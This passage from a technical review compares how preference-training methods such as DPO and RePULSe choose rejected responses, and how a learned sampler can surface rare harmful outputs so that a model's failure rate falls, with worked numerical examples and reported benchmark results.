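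Their experiment fits this prediction. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only had supervised fine-tuning and trained it on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The starting model's win rate was 12.7%. DPO with fresh rejected samples raised it to 37.6%, and plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses raised it to 35.8%. On a smaller dataset, DPO scored 19.0% and fine-tuning scored 18.7%.

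A developer who samples from the policy to penalise its failures also has to pick out the bad samples. Pan and colleagues' other on-policy experiment instead picked out the best ones. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from the starting model, kept the one with the highest reward, and compared it with the existing chosen response. The lower-scoring of the two became the rejected response. Doing this for 10% of prompts raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the existing chosen responses were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Such pairs can teach a model to improve on its usual answers, but they will rarely contain a dangerous response, because each new rejected response was either the model's best attempt or a previously chosen response.

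### The worst sample or a moderately bad one

A common way to build on-policy pairs is to draw several responses per prompt, score them with a reward model, choose the highest-scoring and reject the lowest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that drawing more samples can make the trained model worse, even though it should raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 45.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

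To find out why, they drew 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation s of the rewards for that prompt. They then picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2s, μ − s, μ, μ + s and μ + 2s. These seven positions give 21 pairings, with the higher-reward response as the chosen one. They built a dataset from each pairing and trained four models on each dataset, two versions of Llama-3-8B and two of Mistral-7B, for 84 trained policies.

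The best rejected response was usually at μ − 2s, and the best pairing was most often μ + 2s against μ − 2s. With that pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2%, about three points higher than with the conventional recipe using five samples. Pairs with similar rewards did badly, with μ + 2s against μ + s scoring only 34.6%. No pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO.

Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt, and the results show the pattern more clearly:

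| Rejected response | Win rate with the highest-scoring response chosen | Win rate with the response at μ + 2s chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2s | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − s | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + s | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2s | 28.4% | – |

On 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The differences between rejecting at μ − 2s, at μ − s and at the mean are therefore small enough to be partly chance, at least in the left-hand column. The drop of 7 to 11 points from μ − 2s to the lowest-scoring response is too large to attribute to chance. The safest reading is that rejecting any clearly inferior but ordinary response works well, while rejecting the lowest-scoring one does not.

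The success of their shortcut supports this reading. For developers who cannot generate hundreds of samples, Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random samples and choosing the best of all those available. With this rule, win rates rose for all four models as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the end. The paper describes the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2s. If rewards followed a normal distribution, though, the worst of five would on average lie only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, nearer to μ − s. The rule evidently works without rejecting responses at μ − 2s, the supposed best point.

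They also tried μ − 3s and μ − 4s, which did little better than the lowest-scoring response (44.1% and 43.6% against 43.1%). This result adds little information, because the lowest of 200 normally distributed rewards lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response nearest to μ − 3s or μ − 4s will often be the lowest-scoring one.

They attribute the poor results at the extreme to overfitting. Pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses had the lowest training loss of the six datasets for which they recorded it, but did not give the best model. They also argue mathematically that a larger reward gap saturates the loss and weakens the training signal, but this argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, where they do not appear. Every pair starts with the same loss and gradient weight, however large its reward gap. The signal can fade sooner for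 pairs with a large gap only if the policy finds them easier to separate, which the recorded losses suggest but the reward gap alone does not imply. Another possibility is that the very lowest scores often go to broken text, or to good text that the reward model misjudged, and that learning to avoid either is of little use.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, changing the chosen response affected the win rate more than changing the rejected one. They ranked five responses to each prompt, drawn from various models, by reward. They then trained the same Llama model on different pairs of chosen and rejected responses, averaging three runs for each combination. When they always chose the best response, the win rate on UltraFeedback was 36.5% if they rejected the worst response and 33.6% if they rejected the second best, a difference of about 3 points. Rejecting either of the other two gave results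 in between. When they always rejected the worst response, the win rate rose by about 11 points, from 25.8% to 36.5%, as the chosen response improved from second worst to best.

A stricter test kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average reward gap this way from 1.9 to 3.5 led to a gain of 1.4 points in one comparison, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 led to a gain of 0.8 points in another. Improving the chosen responses instead, while holding the gap roughly constant, led to gains of 7 to 9 points.

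Pan and colleagues got their highest win rate by rejecting the worst of five responses, which Xiao and colleagues also found to work well. Xiao and colleagues got a poor win rate when they rejected the worst of dozens or hundreds of responses, which Pan and colleagues did not try. Their conclusion that rejected responses matter little holds when the rejected response is not unusually bad. Even then it is slightly too strong, because on UltraFeedback, rejecting the worst response gave the best results on four of their five benchmarks, including a gain of about 3 points on a test of truthfulness.

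### Near misses and pairs that are hard to tell apart

A developer can look for rejected responses that are nearly right instead of ranking responses by a single score. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) do this for mathematics in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*. Their verifier compares each step of a solution with a reference solution and scores six kinds of error, such as missing steps, contradictions and a wrong final answer. A *hard negative* resembles a correct solution and the model is confident in it, but it has a decisive flaw.

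In one of their examples, the problem is to find the change from $20 after buying four notebooks at $3 each with 10% off. The rejected solution is correct up to the last line, including the discounted total of $10.80, but the last line subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and gives $8 as the answer.

The experiment started with about 600,000 solutions and kept about 10,000 pairs. For comparison, other models were trained on random pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, random pairs lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65.2% to 64.1%, while hard negatives raised it to 67.1%. On the easier word problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.1% with random pairs and to 80.1% with hard negatives. Two other models of the same size showed the same ordering. The verifier-based method also gave some pairs up to about twice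 the average weight in the loss, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from selecting the rejected responses.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select difficult pairs from an existing dataset. They calculate a DPO-trained model's margin m for each pair and keep the pairs with the smallest margins, which they treat as the most difficult. Training on the most difficult 10% outperformed training on the whole dataset in more than two thirds of their comparisons.

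The argument for choosing pairs with the smallest margin m is that the factor σ(−m) is larger for them. But the margin comes from the selecting model, which is usually not the model being trained. When the new model starts training from its own reference model, every pair has a margin of zero and a factor of ½. The argument can hold later in training if pairs with small margins under one model also have small margins under the other. Ranking by the smallest margin also puts pairs with negative margins first. Some of these are real mistakes by the selecting model, but others may be pairs that an annotator labelled the wrong way round.

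Both methods discard the most obvious failures. Lu and colleagues remove empty and nonsensical solutions, along with those the verifier scores as completely off track. Qi and colleagues drop pairs that an aligned model already separates by a wide margin, and a helpful answer paired with a dangerous one is likely to be such a pair. Discarding these failures makes sense for teaching a model to reason better, but a developer mainly concerned with dangerous answers has reason to keep pairs with a wide margin, because a response can score far below the chosen one and still appear once in a million queries.

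### Weighting single tokens

DPO penalises every token of the rejected response, including the correct parts. This is a bigger problem with near misses, because more of the response is correct. In the notebook example, DPO penalises the correct multiplication and discount along with the faulty subtraction.

Several methods give each rejected token its own weight to reduce this. TIS-DPO bases the weight on the difference between the probabilities that two contrasting models assign to the token, while AAO lowers the weight of a token that closely matches one in the other response. AAO's comparison ignores context, so it would treat the "12" in the faulty subtraction as harmless because "12" also appears in the correct solution.

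Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, compare the effects of training on each token instead. For each rejected token, they calculate the gradient that would make it more likely. They then take its dot product with the gradient that would make the chosen response more likely, and with the average of such gradients over the whole dataset. A large positive result means that penalising the token would also tend to lower chosen responses, so the token gets a smaller weight. The weight is

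σ(−s/S)

where s is the larger of the token's two dot products and S is the largest absolute value of s in that response. Since s/S lies between −1 and 1, the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The method therefore softens the penalty on every rejected token and never removes it from any of them.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. At β = 0.1, the average score was 39.9 before preference training, 41.0 after DPO, 41.3 after TIS-DPO and 42.0 after GAW-PO. GAW-PO had the best score on 8 of the 11 benchmarks, but on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored below the starting model. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but the same weights can be reused for any number of runs on the same data.

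GAW-PO's advantage over DPO was much larger at low values of β, where the policy can move further from the reference model. DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance by β = 0.002, while GAW-PO kept improving and reached an average of 47.8 at β = 0.002. Pan and colleagues' formula may explain why DPO fails at such low values. The exponent 1/β is 500 when β = 0.002, so even a tiny excess of a harmless pattern among the rejected responses enormously reduces that pattern's probability. Dutulescu and colleagues also tried random and uniform weights with the same average as GAW-PO's, and these did worse, which suggests that GAW-PO's gain did not come simply from weakening the whole penalty.

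Token weights seem useful to a developer trying to remove harmful responses, because harmful and helpful answers share much of their ordinary language. But the weights also reduce the penalty on the harmful part of a response by at least a quarter. Dutulescu and colleagues' benchmarks measure ability, so they cannot show whether the harmful part would still become rare enough.

### How often a rare failure becomes the rejected response

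Xiao, Pan, Lu, Dutulescu and their colleagues report win rates and accuracies, which measure the typical answer, rather than failure rates. If a model gave a dangerous answer to one query in 10,000, fixing that would barely change its score on an 805-question benchmark. The recommended rules may therefore be right for improving average quality but not for preventing rare failures.

The four-response example shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the chance that each response becomes the rejected one for this prompt, if a developer samples from the policy and applies one of three rules:

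| Rule for the rejected response | D (dangerous) | C (bad) | B (acceptable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 5 samples | 0.05% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Lowest of 200 samples | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Nearest to μ − 2s, from 200 samples | almost never | almost never | about 99% |

(With five samples, all five are A in the remaining 59% of cases, and the prompt yields no pair.)

The rule that did best on AlpacaEval almost always penalises B. Even if the dangerous answer, D, is among the 200 samples, B is still the response nearest to μ − 2s, so the developer would leave D out of the training data. The example has only four responses and its rewards are far from normally distributed, but the same problem arises with a normal distribution. There, a reward so low that only one response in 10,000 falls below it is 3.7 standard deviations below the mean, while the rule selects responses near two.

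Taking the lowest-scoring of 200 samples is 40 times as likely to penalise D as taking the lowest-scoring of five. Suppose each of the 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts that Pan and colleagues used had its own one-in-10,000 failure. Five samples per prompt would put about 21 of those failures into the dataset. Using 200 would put in about 820, but would require generating and scoring more than 8 million responses. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, going from five samples to 200 made the model's answers worse on average.

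A developer could vary the rule by prompt, rejecting an ordinary inferior response by default and the lowest-scoring one only when its reward falls below a failure threshold such as those Zhao and colleagues used. Most pairs would stay close to what worked best for average quality, and the data would also include the failures that sampling happened to find. This would not increase the chance of sampling a failure. The developer would need about 6,900 samples of this prompt for an even chance of drawing D at least once, and about 690,000 for a one-in-a-million failure.

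## Training a sampler to find the responses to penalise

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, draws the responses to penalise from a second language model, so the policy does not have to produce D first. This *learned sampler*, which the literature calls a proposal, can start as a copy of the policy. It trains alongside the policy, but it learns to give low-reward responses.

### The distribution the sampler should match

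A sampler that simply looked for the worst possible text would soon produce gibberish that the policy would never write. The *reward-weighted target* avoids this by favouring responses that are both low in reward and likely under the policy:

target(y) = p(y) · e^(−λr(y)) / Z

The constant Z, which is the average of e^(−λr) over the policy's own responses, makes the probabilities sum to one. The selection strength λ (β in the paper) sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. At λ = 0 the target is the policy itself, and as λ grows the target narrows to the lowest-scoring responses. The formula matches the one for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed, so the target is what a developer would get by training the current policy to earn low rewards with a KL penalty of strength 1/λ.

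Zhao and colleagues also consider a threshold target. It sets the probability of every response with a reward of η or more to zero and rescales the rest, so it is the policy's own distribution restricted to failures. In the four-response example the targets look like this:

| Response | Reward | Policy | Target, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 2 | Target, threshold −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 90% | 21% | 0.002% | 0 |
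| B | 0 | 9.89% | 17% | 0.01% | 0 |
| C | −4 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% | 91% |
| D | −8 | 0.01% | 52% | 99.7% | 9% |

At λ = 1, D's share of the target is about 5,000 times its probability under the policy, but acceptable answers still make up more than a third of the target. At λ = 2, the target is almost entirely D. The threshold target gives C a much larger share than D because the policy produces C ten times as often, and a response's weight does not depend on how far past the cutoff it falls. That could be an advantage if the reward model's lowest scores are unreliable.

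In limited tests, however, the threshold target did worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons. If none of the sampled responses falls below the threshold, the sampler learns nothing from them. If some do, the target gives no extra weight to the worst of them. The reward-weighted target always gives more weight to worse samples, so the sampler can improve before it has found a response below the threshold.

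The reward model determines which responses the sampler learns to produce. Near the end of training, the Llama sampler gave instructions when asked about stealing a car. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, it produced a confused list of metals that supposedly end up in urine. Much of what RePULSe penalises on harmless prompts is therefore nonsense rather than harmful text.

Both targets depend on the current policy p, so they change at every step. Suppose λ = 2 and training has cut D's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, while C's probability is unchanged. D's share of the target falls from 99.7% to 22%, and C's rises from 0.3% to 75%. If the formula used the frozen reference model in place of p, D's share would stay at 99.7% however rare D became, and training would keep penalising a failure it had already suppressed. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried targets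 based on the reference model and found that they performed worse.

### One training step

For each batch of prompts, RePULSe does the following:

1. Draw a few responses to each prompt from the sampler. Zhao and colleagues drew five per prompt with SmolLM and four with Llama.
2. Score the responses with the reward model.
3. Give each response the importance weight p(y)·e^(−λr(y))/q(y), where q(y) is its probability under the sampler. Divide the weights by their total for that prompt, so that they sum to one.
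4. Use the weighted responses to update the sampler, moving it closer to the target.
5. Draw a separate set of responses from the policy and score them.
6. Update the policy, using its own responses for the reward term and the sampler's weighted responses for the push-down term.

The weights in step 3 correct for differences between the sampler and the target, as in the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues use to measure failure rates. Dividing the weights by their total removes the need to know Z but biases the estimate, and the bias can be large with four or five samples. The weights also then always add up to one, so the policy update penalises something even when every sample is acceptable.

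The policy moves in this direction:

average over y drawn from p of (r(y) − b) · ∇ log p(y) − α · average over y drawn from the target of ∇ log p(y)

The first part is REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline, and r can include the KL penalty. The second is the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with its sign reversed, which is the simplest of several ways to lower a response's probability. Setting the penalty weight α to zero leaves only standard reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 1 and usually got the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced average return too much, and lower ones did little to reduce the failure rate.

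### The push on each response

By the softmax rule, the push-down term changes each response's logit by p(y) − target(y), before multiplying by α. For λ = 1 this is +0.69 for A, −0.07 for B, −0.09 for C and −0.52 for D. A's logit rises even though A makes up 21% of the penalised responses, because the policy gives A more often than the target does. In general, a response's logit rises if its reward is above −(log Z)/λ and falls if it is below. This threshold is about +0.56 when λ = 1, so the term lowers B's logit even though B is acceptable. At λ = 2 the threshold is about −3.4, between the rewards of B and C.

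Adding the two terms, with α = 0.1, λ = 1 and a step size of 1, gives:

| Response | Logit change, reward term | Logit change, push-down term | Probability after reward term only | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.184 | +0.069 | 0.928 | 0.933 |
| B | −0.178 | −0.007 | 0.0710 | 0.0662 |
| C | −0.0058 | −0.0094 | 0.00085 | 0.00079 |
| D | −0.00098 | −0.052 | 0.000086 | 0.000076 |

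The direct push on D is about 53 times as strong as the reward term's. D's probability falls by 24% in this step, compared with 14% from the reward term alone. The improvement is modest because A's rising probability was already lowering the probability of every other response.

The difference is much larger once that effect ends. When only A and D are left, with D at 1 in 10,000, the push-down term cuts the number of steps needed to halve D's probability from about 500 to six. With λ = 2, each tenfold reduction takes about 12 steps, however rare D has become.

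The rate holds only while D dominates the target. With just A and D left, D's share drops to half when the ratio of its probability to A's reaches e^(−λ × reward gap). The gap here is 10, so this happens at about 1 in 22,000 for λ = 1 and 1 in 500 million for λ = 2. Below that ratio, the push on D fades in proportion to its probability, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. The selection strength therefore determines how rare a failure can become before RePULSe's push on it starts to fade.

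These figures assume exact averages over the target. With exact averages, a developer wouldn't need a sampler at all. Zhao and colleagues show that the whole update is then the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with a changed reward:

r(y) − (α/Z) · e^(−λr(y))

With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, this barely alters the rewards of A and B, but lowers C's from −4 to about −13.5 and D's from −8 to about −528. Sampling from the policy with this changed reward would push D down just as hard on average, but through rare, very large updates, because it lacks the sampler that makes D appear more often.

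The bias from dividing by the total makes this more important. Suppose a trainer follows the RePULSe procedure but draws the five samples from the policy. D appears in about one of every 2,000 sets of five, so on average it receives about 0.05% of the weight instead of the 52% it should have. If the samples came from a sampler that matched the target, D would appear in 97% of the sets.

### Large λ and few samples

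Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with λ between 5 and 30, and the best values were towards the lower end for the reward model with the wider range of scores. With so few samples per prompt, these values often come close to penalising only the worst sample.

If the sampler is still similar to the policy, p(y)/q(y) is about the same for every sample and the weights depend only on e^(−λr). Two responses whose rewards differ by 1 have weights in a ratio of e^λ, which is 148 to 1 at λ = 5, so the lower-scoring response gets 99% of their combined weight. A difference of 0.1 splits the weight 62 to 38 at λ = 5 and 95 to 5 at λ = 30. Among five draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 0.67 standard deviations below the next. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a gap of that size gives the lowest response 28 times the weight of the next at λ = 5, and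 hundreds of millions of times the weight at λ = 30.

By contrast, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, the paper that RePULSe builds on, that all the weights are equal when the sampler matches the target. Each of five responses would then get 20%, because the sampler would already be drawing responses with the right probabilities and no correction would be needed.

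A real sampler is unlikely to get that close. At λ = 10, a response that scores half a point lower than another should gain 148 times as much probability relative to the policy. To make the weights roughly equal, the sampler must get this ratio right to within a factor of two or three. Responses can be up to 100 tokens long, and over that length an average error of 5% per token, always in the same direction, would compound to a factor of about 130. One response will therefore usually get most of the weight. It will often be the lowest-scoring one, but it may be one that the sampler produces too rarely compared with the policy.

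So RePULSe often behaves like a rule that rejects the worst of a few samples, similar to the worst-of-five rule that worked well for DPO. Drawing those samples from the trained sampler makes the rule far more likely to find a rare failure.

### Covering every kind of failure

A sampler could get low rewards by learning just one reliable way to produce bad responses, but the policy would then unlearn only that one. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the sampler, q, to minimise KL(target ‖ q), which averages over the target's responses. Training it with PPO or REINFORCE to seek low rewards would instead minimise KL(q ‖ target), which averages over the sampler's own responses.

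Suppose the target is split evenly between an insult and dangerous instructions, and the sampler produces the instructions once in a million draws and the insult otherwise. KL(q ‖ target) is then only 0.69, because it averages over the sampler's own draws, which almost never include the instructions. KL(target ‖ q) is 6.2, and it grows without limit as the instructions become rarer. KL(target ‖ q) is called *mass-covering* because it penalises the sampler for missing parts of the target, while KL(q ‖ target) is called *mode-seeking*. It may not matter if a policy trained to give good answers settles on one good kind, but a sampler that settles on one kind of failure will miss the others.

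The 2024 paper measured both divergences for several training methods. In one test the target was toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, all generated from a single opening line. Lower figures are better:

| Training method | KL(q ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |
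| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 |

PPO did best on the divergence it minimises and was clearly worse than the first two methods at covering the target. The pattern fits the theory, though the gaps are small. On a second task, one-star product reviews, contrastive twist learning was best in both directions. On a third, filling in missing text, distributional policy gradient was best in both, probably because that task provided exact samples from the target, which a developer looking for failures does not have.

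In another test, the target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by sampling from the original model could take hundreds of thousands of draws. The trained sampler came close to reproducing the target with orders of magnitude fewer draws, even though it had learned from its own imperfect samples. This is good evidence that a sampler can learn to find a rare failure. But the original model stayed fixed while the sampler learned, whereas in RePULSe the policy keeps changing.

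In practice, the mass-covering objective can miss responses that the sampler rarely produces, because the trainer estimates the average over the target from the sampler's own draws. In the example above, the dangerous instructions would get an enormous weight if they appeared, but they appear only once in a million draws. Until the sampler draws them, training can't correct for their absence.

A large λ also reduces coverage. On the example's rewards, λ = 5 gives D all but 2 in 100 million of the target's probability, and C would overtake D only after the policy's probability of D fell below about 2 in a trillion. A sampler that matched this target perfectly would keep producing D and almost never produce C. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the sampler's imperfections may have helped, since it draws a mixture of bad responses and the weights then select the worst of them. Raising or lowering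 λ during training did not improve their results.

### Contrastive twist learning

A response receives a reward only once it is complete, but for the sampler to match the target, its probabilities at every token must reflect how likely each continuation is to lead to a low-reward response.

Suppose A and B begin with the word "I", and C and D begin with "Sure". The policy starts with "Sure" 0.11% of the time. With λ = 1, the average of e^(−r) over the policy's completions is about 321 after "Sure" and 0.22 after "I". Weighting each opening's probability by its average and normalising gives "Sure" a probability of 61.5% under the target distribution. At the first word, before anything bad has been written, the sampler must therefore choose "Sure" about 560 times as often as the policy does.

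The number that multiplies the policy's probability of a partial response is called a *twist*. The best possible twist is the one just used, the average of e^(−λr) over the policy's completions. Nobody can calculate it for a real model because there are too many completions, so the 2024 paper trains a network to approximate it. *Contrastive twist learning* updates the twist ψ at each token position in this direction:

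average over partial responses from the target of ∇ log ψ − average over partial responses from the current approximation of ∇ log ψ

The current approximation is the policy's distribution multiplied by the current twist. The first term raises the twist for openings that lead to failures, and the second lowers it for openings that are already likely under the approximation. Both terms are averages, which the trainer estimates from the same sampled responses with different weights. Only the first term's weights use the actual rewards.

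The twist can also be fitted by regression, predicting e^(−λr) or its logarithm from partial responses. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes a problem with this approach in discrete diffusion models, which is that if the training samples come from the original model, the predictions can be least accurate where the target has most of its probability. Consistent with this, soft Q-learning, which also uses a squared error, did worse than contrastive learning in both directions on the toxic stories.

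RePULSe represents the twist differently from the 2024 method. The 2024 method either adds a small output layer to the policy, which limits what the twist can learn, or trains a separate model, which means running both models to generate each token. RePULSe's sampler is a complete language model, and the twist at each token is the sampler's probability for that token divided by the policy's. The trainer can therefore generate text with the sampler alone and run the policy once over the finished response.

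### How the simpler method locks onto one response

With this change, the second term of the contrastive update averages to zero, leaving *distributional policy gradient*, a simpler method that raises the sampler's probability of each response in proportion to its importance weight. With unlimited samples, both methods would make the same update. Zhao and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well in the two-token experiment, but that the simpler one gave a worse trade-off between reward and failure rate in the larger experiments.

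They traced a problem to prompts for which every sample was the same. If all four draws are the same response, each gets a weight of ¼, whatever its reward. Distributional policy gradient then makes that response more likely, even if it isn't a bad one, so the next four draws are more likely to be identical too. Only a batch that contains a different response can correct this. If the sampler gives one response 99% of the time, about 96% of four-draw batches contain nothing else, and each of them pushes the sampler further towards that response.

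In contrastive twist learning, the second term gives the same four responses the same equal weights, so the two terms cancel and the sampler does not change. This stops the feedback loop but does not reverse its effects. A sampler that already gives one response almost every time will learn nothing from most batches for that prompt.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second term works like the baseline in REINFORCE, which also averages to zero but reduces noise. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) provides independent support, reporting that adding a baseline to distributional policy gradient lowered the variance of its updates and brought the model closer to the target.

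They go further and argue that the contrastive update is exactly zero for every sample once the sampler matches the target. With RePULSe's version of the twist, this holds only for the first token. At later positions, the current approximation takes the earlier tokens from the policy, while the target takes them from its own distribution. In the example, the policy opens with "Sure" 0.11% of the time and the target 61.5%, so the two terms do not cancel at the second token. The average update is still zero, but some noise remains.

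Neither method solves the problem of learning at the start, when the sampler rarely draws the responses it is meant to find. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* reports that twists become hard to learn when the target responses are unlikely under the original model, because informative rewards are too sparse. It addresses this by repeatedly refining the original model towards the target. Zhao and colleagues expect the same difficulty for RePULSe with better-trained models, which may fail too rarely to give the sampler much to learn from. A sampler that starts as a copy of the policy and draws five responses per visit would first see D after about 2,000 visits to the prompt. It can see D sooner only if learning to give milder failures such as C also makes D more likely, through shared parameters.

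### Using the same target to choose DPO's rejected responses

A developer could also use the reward-weighted target to supply the rejected responses for DPO. Combining two published formulas gives the policy that DPO would then converge to.

Take the chosen responses from the reference model and the rejected ones, independently, from the reference model tilted towards low rewards:

w(y) = p_ref(y) and l(y) = p_ref(y) · e^(−λr(y)) / Z

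By Pan and colleagues' formula, DPO's optimum is proportional to p_ref(y)·(w(y)/l(y))^(1/β). The reference probabilities in w and l cancel, which leaves w(y)/l(y) = Z·e^(λr(y)). Z is the same for every response, so

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · e^(λr(y)/β)

This is the optimal policy under the ordinary KL-penalised objective with a penalty of strength β/λ. At λ = 1, it is the optimal RLHF policy for the same β. Increasing λ has the same effect on the optimum as decreasing β, so DPO with β = 0.1 and λ = 5 would have the same optimal policy as RLHF with a penalty of strength 0.02.

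Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) derived the converse in *Differential Information*. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, DPO reaches a desired policy p* when the rejected responses follow a distribution proportional to p_ref(y)·(p_ref(y)/p*(y))^β. If p* is the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, this distribution simplifies to p_ref(y)·e^(−r(y)), the reward-weighted target at λ = 1. In a synthetic test on simple softmax distributions, DPO trained on such pairs came closer to the desired policy than four other preference losses did.

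In the example at λ = 1, A is chosen and B rejected in 15.5% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 2.1%. The ratio between the two is e², which equals the odds of people preferring A to B under the Bradley–Terry model, given rewards of +2 and 0. DPO uses the reversed pairs, which a developer might want to delete as mistakes, to estimate how much better A is. Without them, the loss would keep falling as the policy pushed B's probability towards zero.

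The result depends on drawing the responses independently and leaving the pairs in the order they were drawn. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO's optimum generally has no explicit formula if a developer draws both responses from one distribution and asks people which is better, and their preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In the ideal case, then, DPO's goal stays the same when the developer rejects low-reward responses more often. The practical differences come from sampling and finite training. D is the rejected response in 52% of these pairs, compared with 0.05% if the developer rejects the worst of five policy samples. A dataset of a few thousand pairs would therefore contain many comparisons involving D instead of perhaps one or none, and DPO would lower D's probability from the first steps. But the developer still needs a way to draw from the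 tilted distribution, which the learned sampler is meant to provide.

RePULSe itself does have a different optimum, because its push-down term amounts to a change in the reward. Setting its expected update to zero gives a policy proportional to

p_ref(y) · e^((r(y) − (α/Z)·e^(−λr(y)))/β)

where Z is now the average of e^(−λr) under the final policy. Take the four probabilities as the reference model's, with β = 1, λ = 1 and α = 0.1. Ordinary RLHF would end with D at about five in a billion and B at 1.5%. RePULSe would end with D at zero for all practical purposes and B at 0.8%, so it would also remove almost half of the remaining acceptable answers.

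Better sampling or a better-tuned α would not remove this loss of return. Zhao and colleagues show that a policy's average return falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the best policy under the ordinary objective. That best policy still gives D some probability, so any policy that makes D rarer must differ from it and have a lower return.

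## Deciding whether a separate sampler is worth its cost

A training step with RePULSe takes about twice as much computation as a step of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the trainer generates one set of responses from the sampler and another from the policy. The sampler is also a second trainable model, so it takes up extra memory. Generating responses from the policy alone and giving the worst ones more weight uses less computation and memory.

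### Changing the reward

RePULSe's push-down term is the average of ∇ log p(y) over the reward-weighted target, p(y)·e^(−λr(y))/Z. Because the target contains the factor p(y), this is also a weighted average over the policy's own responses:

Σ [p(y)·e^(−λr(y))/Z] · ∇ log p(y) = average over y drawn from p of [e^(−λr(y))/Z] · ∇ log p(y)

Subtracting α times this average from the REINFORCE update gives

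average over y drawn from p of [r(y) − (α/Z)·e^(−λr(y)) − b] · ∇ log p(y)

This explains the earlier result that RePULSe with exact averages is ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra penalty on low rewards.

The push-down term is also the gradient of α log Z, since Z is the policy's average of e^(−λr). On average, then, RePULSe's updates increase

average of r − α · log(average of e^(−λr))

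The second part is an exponential transformation, an old way of expressing aversion to risk. Zhao and colleagues trace such transformations to 1972 work on decision-making.

The penalty depends on the prompt, because Z does. For any prompt, e^(−λr)/Z averages to one over the policy's responses, so the average penalty is always α, even if the policy's worst response is merely dull. Zhao and colleagues also tried a simpler transformed reward, which drops Z and uses the same coefficient for every prompt. For example, suppose λ = 2 and a second prompt has only two possible responses, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Without Z, the average penalty is about 7,700 times larger on the four-response prompt than on this one.

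Dropping Z also seems to rule out a high selection strength. The transformed reward worked best with λ between about 0.3 and 1, compared with 5 to 30 for RePULSe. This is probably because, at λ = 5, a response with a reward of −5 would receive a penalty of e^25 (about 72 billion) times the coefficient. RePULSe avoids this because its weights add up to one for each prompt.

A cruder transformation subtracts a fixed amount from every reward below a cutoff. In preliminary tests on SmolLM, it did about as well as the exponential one. Penalising responses with rewards below −3 worked better than penalising those below −5, even though only those below −5 counted as failures. (The paper omits the minus signs here, but the context implies them.) Zhao and colleagues suspect that learning to avoid the milder failures also made the worse ones less likely.

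None of these transformations makes D appear more often.

### Training on the worst fraction of responses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean reward of the worst fraction of responses, can also replace average reward as the training objective. Write f for the fraction and c for the cutoff, the reward at which the worst fraction f ends. The gradient is then

(1/f) × average over y drawn from p of min(r(y) − c, 0) · ∇ log p(y)

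Responses that score at or above the cutoff contribute nothing. In the four-response example with f = 1%, the cutoff is 0, so the update directly penalises C and D but not the acceptable answer B. With a step size of 1, D's logit falls by 0.08, about 80 times as much as in the ordinary step.

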